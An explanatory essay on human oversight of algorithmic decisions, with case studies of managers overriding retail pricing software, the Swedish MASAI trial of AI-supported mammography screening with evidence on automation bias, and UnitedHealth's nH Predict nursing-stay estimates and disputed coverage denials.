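Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses software to set a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Every week the software forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and chooses the discounts with the highest predicted profit. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, can replace the software's price with a lower one. They replaced about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

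These managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is going out of favour before it appears in the sales data. But a manager gives a product the same discount in every country. Suppose a coat costs Zalando €50 and sells for €100 at full price. The software discounts it by 10% in Sweden, where it sells well, and by 40% in Spain, where it does not. If the manager sees the unsold Spanish stock and sets a 50% discount everywhere, the profit on each coat sold in Sweden falls from €40 to zero.

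Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested the managers' discounts in two experiments. Before each one, Zalando's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at its own, and Zalando rated each discount by the difference. The pilot covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days and included only discounts in the lower-rated half. The full trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and included all discounts. In both, Zalando blocked the managers' discounts for randomly chosen clusters of similar products. Randomising single products could have distorted the comparison, because shoppers might have switched from a full-price boot to a similar discounted one.

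| Discounts blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, lower-rated half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Full trial, all discounts | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (within chance) |
| Full trial, lower-rated half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (within chance) |
| Full trial, higher-rated half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% looks large because the products had been earning so little. With managers' discounts in place, one half of the pilot's products made a profit and the other half made a loss. The lower-rated half was probably the one losing money. If so, blocking the discounts there turned every €100 of loss into a profit of about €44.

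Across the whole range, blocking every override had no clear effect on profit, because good and bad overrides largely offset each other. Zalando could tell them apart beforehand with a prediction its software already made, so Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only the discounts predicted to do badly.

This filter has a weakness because it rates managers by the software's own forecast. If a manager knows that a celebrity has just worn a jacket and the software lacks that information, the rating cannot give the manager credit for it. The paper's explanation of the successful overrides also leaves less room for private knowledge than one might expect. Safety limits prevent the software from changing a price too far in one week, but a manager can exceed them. When the software's prediction favours a deeper discount, the manager can set a price that the software could not set alone. Some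 of the managers' profit may therefore have come from loosening a limit.

### Pharmacy managers who raised prices

A Chinese pharmacy chain gave store managers more freedom than Zalando did. Headquarters normally used historical sales data to set the same prices in every store. From September to December 2018, managers of ten stores could set the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs within a permitted range. Liang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, compared these drugs with similar ones in the same stores whose prices headquarters still controlled. The company did not randomise the stores, so the evidence is weaker than Zalando's.

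The managers did little for two months, then raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%. Unit sales of those drugs fell by 7.5%. The study reports a 28.7% fall in revenue, but these two changes alone would reduce revenue by only about 2%, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Managers responded to what they knew about their neighbourhoods. In stores with more than ten competitors within a kilometre, prices and sales did not change significantly. Prices rose and sales fell in stores with fewer competitors, where managers seem to have overestimated how high a price customers would accept. Managers with less experience at the company also did worse.

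Yixin (Iris) Wang, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in an article from Gies College of Business (2024). A manager can immediately see how a higher price changes the margin on each sale but cannot easily see how many customers will leave. In the researchers' laboratory version, people also raised prices, and raised them more when they had to click a button to see demand information.

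### Why managers reject good advice

Zara's managers also focused on the figures that were easiest to see. In 2008 the fashion chain piloted software that recommends clearance prices, and revenue rose by almost 6%. After Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, country managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used data from seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

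Before the software arrived, managers set prices largely by how many weeks the stock would last, and many continued to do so. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week of stock raised the probability of departing from the software's recommendation by 2.3% and the size of the departure by 10.8%. Those managers also departed from it more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to rely more on the software when they had more prices to set.

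Zara let managers overrule the software's recommendations, so it tried to persuade them to follow the advice. It first showed them the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether the figure was good. With both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The study did not measure whether each departure from the recommendations lost money. The main reason to think many did is the pilot's revenue gain.

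Managers override a lot of good advice, but people may be less willing to use the software at all if a company removes that option. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from equally accurate people. 66% chose the model when they had to accept the advice unchanged. The share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the advice, but their adjustments reduced accuracy.

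Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much money the adjustments lose. Suppose a decision based on the model's advice is worth €10 more than one made without it. In 100 decisions, the option to adjust leads to seven more uses of the model, which are worth €70. The option is then worthwhile as long as the 73 users' adjustments lose less than about €0.96 each on average.

A laboratory experiment on pricing found a similar effect on uptake. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants could hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the version, and significantly more did so when they could override it. Prices were lower than when two people competed, whether or not participants could override the algorithm, although economists worry that such algorithms learn to keep prices high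 together.

### Limiting what managers can override

The most direct way to use these results is to allow overrides only where they have increased profit. In the 2025 spare-parts experiment, the 10% of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year produced 66% of the net gain from merchants' adjustments. The top 30% produced 107%, because adjustments to the remaining products lost money overall. Had the chain let merchants adjust only the top 30%, it would have earned slightly more and spared them work on the rest. This probably overstates the benefit, since the same data identified the best products, so a company should test the rule on a new period. Permission to override should also expire, because a new part that needs a merchant's judgement this year will have its own sales record in three years.

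Deciding which managers deserve discretion is much harder. If the profit from an override has a standard deviation (s) of €200 and the company wants to detect an average effect (d) of €20, the rule of thumb n ≈ 16s²/d² gives a sample of 1,600 overrides that took effect and 1,600 that the company blocked. A manager who makes 30 a week would take about two years to provide them. The company can pool many managers' results to judge whether overrides help for a type of product, but a single manager's results will mostly reflect luck.

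Requiring managers to give a reason for each override would help a company distinguish new information from habit, though none of these trials tested it. As with Amazon's purchasing managers, a long written justification can discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. Choosing from a short list, with options such as "supplier reports rising orders" or "local event", would take seconds and let the company compare results for each reason. Managers will not always choose the true reason, however, and one who gives in to a supplier is unlikely to record that. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides helped when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had poorly aligned incentives.

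A cap on the number of overrides makes managers choose which changes to make. If a manager's best 100 changes in a month earn €50 each and the next 400 lose €10 each, all 500 together earn €1,000, while the best 100 alone earn €5,000. The cap works only if managers know which of their changes are best, and it needs an exception for unusual weeks when hundreds of overrides are justified. Limiting the size of each change is riskier, because it stops managers from correcting the algorithm's large mistakes.

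Companies can also use overrides as data. In a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, described in Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, workers were reluctant to follow the software's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once the advice included their own forecasts. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2023) went further and trained a separate model on each salesperson's past prices at an aluminium retailer. Salespeople who saw their own model's price in real time earned more profit, even though the model lacked their private knowledge of the deal. The researchers attribute the gain to more consistent pricing over time.

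Overrides also change the data the software learns from, as CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) explains in its summary of new work by Maxime Cohen and co-authors. Suppose the software recommends €40 for an umbrella, a manager sets €30 because rain is coming, and the shop sells 50 in a day. The records show strong sales at €30 and have no data for €40. When the software is retrained, it may attribute the sales to the lower price when the rain caused them. To avoid this, the company should store the recommended price, the manager's price and the reason for the override together. It should also continue to ignore a small random share of overrides, as the car-parts chain did in its trial, so that it has some sales data at the software's price.

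### Who controls the prices

At Zalando, the average product category contains about 39,000 products, and the software revises their prices every week. A manager who spent 30 seconds on each product would need 325 hours, or about eight working weeks, to review them all. Managers formally oversee all these prices, but they cannot check most of them, so their real authority covers only the small share they pick out.

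A second group, the pricing managers, approves the proposed discounts for each country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the total discount fits the country's limits and do not examine individual prices. A bad discount on one coat can get through because this step was not designed to catch it.

The company's objective also affects the prices of products that no manager has touched. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a presentation on Zalando's pricing, describes the goal as to maximize profit over the year, subject to targets for revenue, profit and average discount in each country. When the full trial blocked managers' discounts, prices across the whole range fell by about 0.3%. Huelden and colleagues believe the software was balancing the overall price level. If so, a manager who cuts the price of a boot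 may cause the software to raise other prices, and whoever sets the country's targets has more influence on the average price than the manager does.

Responsibility for the result varies by company. At Zara, one country manager is responsible for clearance prices, with support from a small committee. The pharmacy managers earned a commission proportional to their store's revenue, so they shared the loss when customers left. The customers who paid more for medicine or went to another shop appear in these studies only as changes in revenue.

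### What a short trial can miss

Most of these studies measure profit or revenue over weeks or months. Zalando sold far fewer units when it blocked discounts, and two weeks is too short to show what it later earned or lost on the unsold clothes. A fashion retailer may have to clear them at a much lower price at the end of the season, so the trials could overstate the benefit of blocking discounts.

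Rare disasters are even harder to measure. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose a retailer's software would make a £1 million mistake once every five years that a manager would stop, and that managers' overrides otherwise cost the retailer £5,000 a fortnight. A two-week trial has less than a 1% chance of including the disaster, so it will almost certainly favour ending overrides. Over five years, ending them would save £650,000 and lose £1 million. Even a full year without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that such mistakes happen less than three times a year.

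Managers would not necessarily catch the mistake. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, students were less likely to adjust advice about strangers' maths scores when it contained larger errors, and the adjustments they did make were smaller. Shop managers know their products better than the students knew those scores, and a coat priced at one penny is easier to recognise as wrong, but a manager with 39,000 products might not see it. In addition to allowing managers everyday discretion, a retailer can require a person's approval whenever the software proposes a price below cost or outside a set range.

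## Breast-cancer screening: a randomised trial of fewer human readings

A breast-screening programme can take two years to discover that it missed a cancer, because nobody knows about the tumour until the woman finds a lump or returns for her next scan. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers reduced the number of times radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and then followed the women long enough to count the missed cancers. Software replaced the second radiologist for most women, but at least one radiologist still decided every case.

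### Two readers for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening in southern Sweden finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, and a small tumour can be hard to tell from healthy tissue, so a single reader may overlook it. In Skåne, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see what the first concluded. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

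A second reader finds few extra cancers. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), cited a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 people screened, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Breast radiologists are also scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes double reading as difficult to sustain in several countries.

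### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. ScreenPoint had developed the program with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, in which more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers were marked. The trial used version 1.7.0 as a locked model, so radiologists' findings during the trial did not change how it scored mammograms.

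A biopsy is much better evidence than a chargeback or a repaid loan, but it still leaves a selective-labels gap because doctors normally take one only after a radiologist has recalled the woman. ScreenPoint narrowed the gap by including earlier mammograms in which a cancer was visible but radiologists had not detected it. Medical software does not always have such good records to learn from. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an American program that used past health spending as a stand-in for illness when it selected patients for extra care. The program overlooked many Black patients because less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

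MASAI assigned 105,934 women at random, half to this procedure and half to ordinary double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Each of the 16 radiologists rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. In the software group, the radiologist saw the score, read the image and then switched on marks showing suspicious areas. These marks appeared only on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The radiologist was told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

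Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to miss less on high-scoring ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when mammograms are sorted by risk, radiologists may change their threshold for recalling a woman without realising it.

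Results for the first 40,000 women in the software group show how well the score separated them.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

If a second reader found 10% more cancers in every group, that would mean about one extra cancer per 140 readings among women with a score of 10, but only about one per 50,000 among women with scores of 1 to 7. The trial therefore used second readers where they were most likely to find additional cancers.

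### Fewer readings, more cancers found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported results for all the women.

| Result | Software and one or two readers (53,043 women) | Two readers (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
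| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with the software. In the software group, 7.2% of the women had two readers because they scored 10, and another 0.7% had two because the software failed to produce a score. The rest of the extra readings came from consensus meetings, which were about equally common in both groups.

The trial counted readings but did not measure the time they took. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 970 hours of a radiologist's work. The real saving may be smaller, because radiologists need time to check the software's marks. In a separate experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

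The software group had 83 more recalls, of which 76 were additional detected cancers and 7 were additional false alarms. Its cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in the other group, a 29% difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they started and may never do so. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type least likely to become dangerous.

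The software may detect some cancers less well. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the software group and 40 in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, but these tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to be discovered between screenings.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

MASAI's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. This number measures the programme's failures. A rise in cancers found at screening is harder to interpret because some of them would never have harmed the woman, and finding and treating those is overdiagnosis. Interval cancers also generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Deaths would be a still better measure but take much longer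 to count. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explained in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute.

This outcome is slow to measure because about 98% of the women had no recall and therefore no biopsy, so the researchers had to wait to see which of them developed cancer. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers then followed them for two years and waited about six more months for the Swedish cancer registry to record all the cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

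There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, which works out at 82 cases and 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88. With so few cases, the uncertainty is large. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.15

which gives a 95% range for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the software if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, a limit of 1.20. The result passed, but only just. It is compatible with a fall of a third and with a rise of almost a fifth. If the software really prevents 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of showing it.

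*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, calls the 12% fall nonsignificant but still says the trial confirms a role for such software in screening. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the same fall a clinically relevant improvement. He also notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

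Screening found 76 more cancers with the software, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have caused trouble. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these two kinds of cancer. If earlier detection explains the extra cancers, the women in the software group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

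Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They divide the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the software group. Finding harmless tumours also raises this figure. If the software had prevented no interval cancers and the 76 extra cancers had all been harmless, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. The types of cancer found make this extreme case unlikely, but the fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit than the rise in sensitivity.

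### Updating a locked model

ScreenPoint has since produced version 2.1. No company could run a five-year trial for every release, so regulators need another way to judge updates.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device in a particular form, and the manufacturer must normally apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 added another route, the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without a new application. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change does not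 require a new assessment if the maker set it out in advance and the original assessment covered it.

Under such a plan, the regulator approves the test that a new model must pass instead of the model itself, so the choice of test is crucial. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its screening program if the new version gives the top score of 10 to at least 87% of the cancers in a reserved set, without giving that score to more women overall. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara's old and new versions on past mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so it would have easily passed the first requirement. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, against 45.0% for the old version. A test based only on cancers that radiologists had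 already found would have shown a large improvement, although the new version was no better at recognising the ones they had missed.

MASAI's researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms to run updated versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This is much faster than a new trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores. When many versions are tested, one may also pass by luck, as with Deng's candidate thresholds.

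A model can also fail without being updated. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge the model's overall accuracy. Lång and colleagues therefore say that hospitals need a system to monitor screening software once it is in use.

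### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

In a trial like MASAI, researchers cannot tell which of the software's mistakes misled a radiologist. Experiments on automation bias avoid this problem by introducing mistakes deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

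Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The review rule's d, the share of the system's errors that a reviewer catches, was therefore about 0.2 for inexperienced radiologists and below 0.5 even for very experienced ones. These values probably underestimate d in ordinary practice, because the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

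Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on the kind of mistake. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for weak spots in the arteries. False alarms from the software led inexperienced readers to rate only 23.3% of harmless cases as unremarkable, down from 63.3%. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

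Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues tested a commercial mammography program, and AuntMinnie reported their results in July 2026. Ten readers each examined 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. For cancers the software did not flag, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Eye tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less closely. For healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged, the readers were right 39% of the time with it, up from 21% without it.

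Readers in the Nottingham experiment could check a marked area by looking at it, but had nothing specific to check when there was no mark. MASAI's radiologists also rejected many warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the software placed in the riskiest 1%, even though their instructions favoured recall.

Software can therefore help on average while harming some patients. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and a radiologist working alone would find 71 of the tumours. Software marks 90 of them, and with its help she finds 85% of those but only 39% of the ten it leaves unmarked. She now finds about 80 tumours instead of 71, but among the ten unmarked ones she finds about four instead of seven. MASAI's overall results include both effects but don't show which women were harmed because the software left their cancers unmarked.

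Neither training nor suspicion of computers fully solves the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. Because all the doctors had the training, the trial could not show whether it helped. In another experiment, bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from software or from a human expert. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also points to the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which readers reject the software's advice.

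### Skill after routine use

Bainbridge expected operators to lose their skill at tasks that a machine did for them. Sánchez searched the medical literature for evidence of this and found one study that measured it directly, a 2025 paper by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer.

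Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of 6 percentage points is larger than chance would usually produce, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

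Nobody assigned the periods or the patients at random, so other explanations are possible. Once the software was available, doctors may have used it for the patients who seemed most likely to have growths and examined the others without it. The season or some other change at the centres could also have affected the results. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts, and the study does not show whether the doctors saw less well, hurried or relied on help that was not there.

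A loss of this size would not cancel out the benefit if doctors nearly always had the software. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Given that gain of 14.4 points and the Polish loss of 6 points, doctors would find more adenomas overall if they used the software in at least about 30% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. The loss would matter most when the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it.

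Loss of skill could also have distorted MASAI, because the same radiologists read for both groups. If using the software had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the double-reading group, and the software would have looked better than it was. The double-reading group's rate was 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the first report. Subtracting those results from the final ones gives about 4.6 for women who joined later, a fall small enough to be chance. The software group's rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2, which Hernström and colleagues suggest was because radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more. Random assignment had them read without the software in about half their sessions, which would not happen in ordinary hospital use.

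### Who sets the score for a second reader

ScreenPoint set the scoring scale, and the researchers chose the cut-off for a second reader. The company had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% of MASAI's scored 10, so about 1,500 fewer women had a second reader than the calibration implied. A new version of the software can likewise change how many women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps its rule of two readers for a score of 10.

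The cut-off also involves a judgement about how much a missed cancer matters. Women with scores of 8 or 9 had 4.7 cancers per 1,000, almost the same as the 5.1 found among all women in the double-reading group. If a second reader finds a tenth more cancers, finding one more in this group takes about 2,100 second readings, slightly fewer than the 2,300 that European programmes accept. Giving these women two readers would have reduced the saving in readings among the first 80,000 women from 44% to about 37%. The argument for one reader is that the software marks suspicious areas on these images, so a second radiologist would probably add less than usual. The programme saves money by omitting the second reading, but most of the harm from a missed tumour falls on the woman.

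### When the reader and the software both miss a cancer

A radiologist made the final decision for every woman in MASAI. Lång and colleagues describe this as a practical way to meet legal requirements, since the law on software that reads mammograms alone is still uncertain. The radiologist who gave the all-clear is therefore the obvious person to blame for a missed cancer, though a miss does not prove negligence. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. For the others, a careful radiologist could reasonably have seen nothing wrong.

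Courts normally judge negligence against what doctors customarily do, and Sánchez points out that custom is unsettled while some hospitals use AI and others do not. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for ignoring AI advice that was correct.

A patient might also argue that the hospital was at fault for removing the second reader that the guidelines recommend. A hospital that follows the trial's procedure has a good defence in MASAI. The defence is weaker if the hospital lets beginners read alone, because in the trial only radiologists with more than two years' experience could do so.

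A claim against the manufacturer is harder. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from December 2026, treats software as a product, but the patient must show that the product was defective. Even when it works as its maker intended, a program that gives a top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening gives the rest a lower score. Sweden's patient insurance partly avoids this dispute because it can pay for avoidable injuries without proof of negligence.

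An opinion article that Sánchez cites says the body that handles claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a system's recommendation. A radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour has 72 seconds for each. She could probably write a reason only when she disagrees with the software, which would leave no note when both miss the same cancer.

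## Health insurance: nH Predict and the length of nursing care

nH Predict, a program owned by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will stay in an American nursing facility. The estimate influences when the insurer checks whether it should still pay. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, and the central question is whether doctors or software ended their coverage.

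### How the program estimates a stay

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Private insurers run these plans and are paid per member, so they make more money when members use less care. After a hospital stay, a plan covers time in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs daily nursing or therapy that only such a facility can practically provide.

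nH Predict compares a new patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in its database, according to the plaintiffs' account in *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* reports that the database holds about six million patients. If earlier patients of a similar age who had a broken hip and lived alone stayed in nursing care for 17 days on average, the program would estimate about 17 days for a similar new patient. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help they will need afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital.

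How long earlier patients stayed is a poor measure of how long they needed to stay. A patient who goes home on day 17 and falls on day 20 still adds a 17-day stay to the record. UnitedHealth has not published how often it updates the model.

### From an estimate to a denial

UnitedHealth describes the procedure in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed staff work for naviHealth as care coordinators. They can approve care but cannot deny it. They use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review. At that review, they collect the facility's records and either extend cover or refer the case to a medical director. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, make the denials. The company says the directors judge each case individually without relying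 on nH Predict, and that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set review dates.

On this account, a human is involved in every denial. The estimate can still affect the result by changing how often a case is reviewed, because each review can end payment. Suppose a patient needs 35 days of care, and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending her cover. With reviews on days 20 and 30, her chance of losing cover too early is 19%. If a shorter estimate leads to reviews on days 14, 21 and 28, the chance rises to 27%, even though the doctors are just as careful.

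A successful appeal may also bring only a short reprieve. Frank Perry, one of the patients in the lawsuit, received notice on 10 May 2023 that his cover would end. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), a reviewer overturned that decision on 13 May. He received a second notice on 15 May and lost both appeals against it.

### A target of one per cent

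InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a 2023 report by the health news outlet STAT, based on internal documents, that UnitedHealth managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates, according to FindLaw. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide.

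Chance has much more effect on whether one employee meets a 1% target than on whether a company does. Suppose the estimates are right on average, with a mean of 17 days, but actual stays typically differ from them by 8 days in either direction. If a coordinator has 100 patients a year, her patients' average stay would typically differ from the average estimate by about 0.8 days, or nearly 5%, through chance alone. She would land within 1% in roughly one year out of six. For 10,000 patients, the typical difference is about 0.5%, so a company with an accurate model would meet the target almost every year.

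The target is therefore reasonable as a test of the model across the whole company, but an individual coordinator would find it nearly impossible to meet reliably without changing how long people stayed. She can't deny care, but she can schedule a review earlier and refer more of the doubtful cases to a doctor. It is unclear from the public accounts at which level managers applied the target.

Such a target also makes the program's accuracy harder to judge. Coordinators influence the length of stay that the program predicts, whereas Amazon's warehouse managers do not control how many packages arrive. If coordinators work towards the estimate, stays will match it even if it misjudged what patients needed.

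### What appeals can show about errors

The most quoted number in the case is a 90% error rate. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had this error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that insurers or judges later reversed. It therefore leaves out denials that nobody contested, and it does not measure how far the estimated number of days was from the number a patient needed.

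If 2 of every 1,000 denied patients appeal and 90% of them win, the appeals reveal fewer than 2 wrong denials and leave the other 998 denials unexamined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest may be much lower than 90%. It could also be high, since frail patients may lack the energy or help to appeal even when they have a strong case.

Firmer figures exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, far more than the complaint's 0.2%, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The contractor naviHealth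 handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them. When patients appealed its denials, insurers reversed 97%.

At the overall rates, 180 of every 1,000 denials went to appeal, and insurers reversed 171 of those. So at least 17% of the denials were wrong by the insurers' own later judgement. If every patient who did not appeal also qualified, the figure would be 99%. Only an audit sample of unappealed denials could narrow this range.

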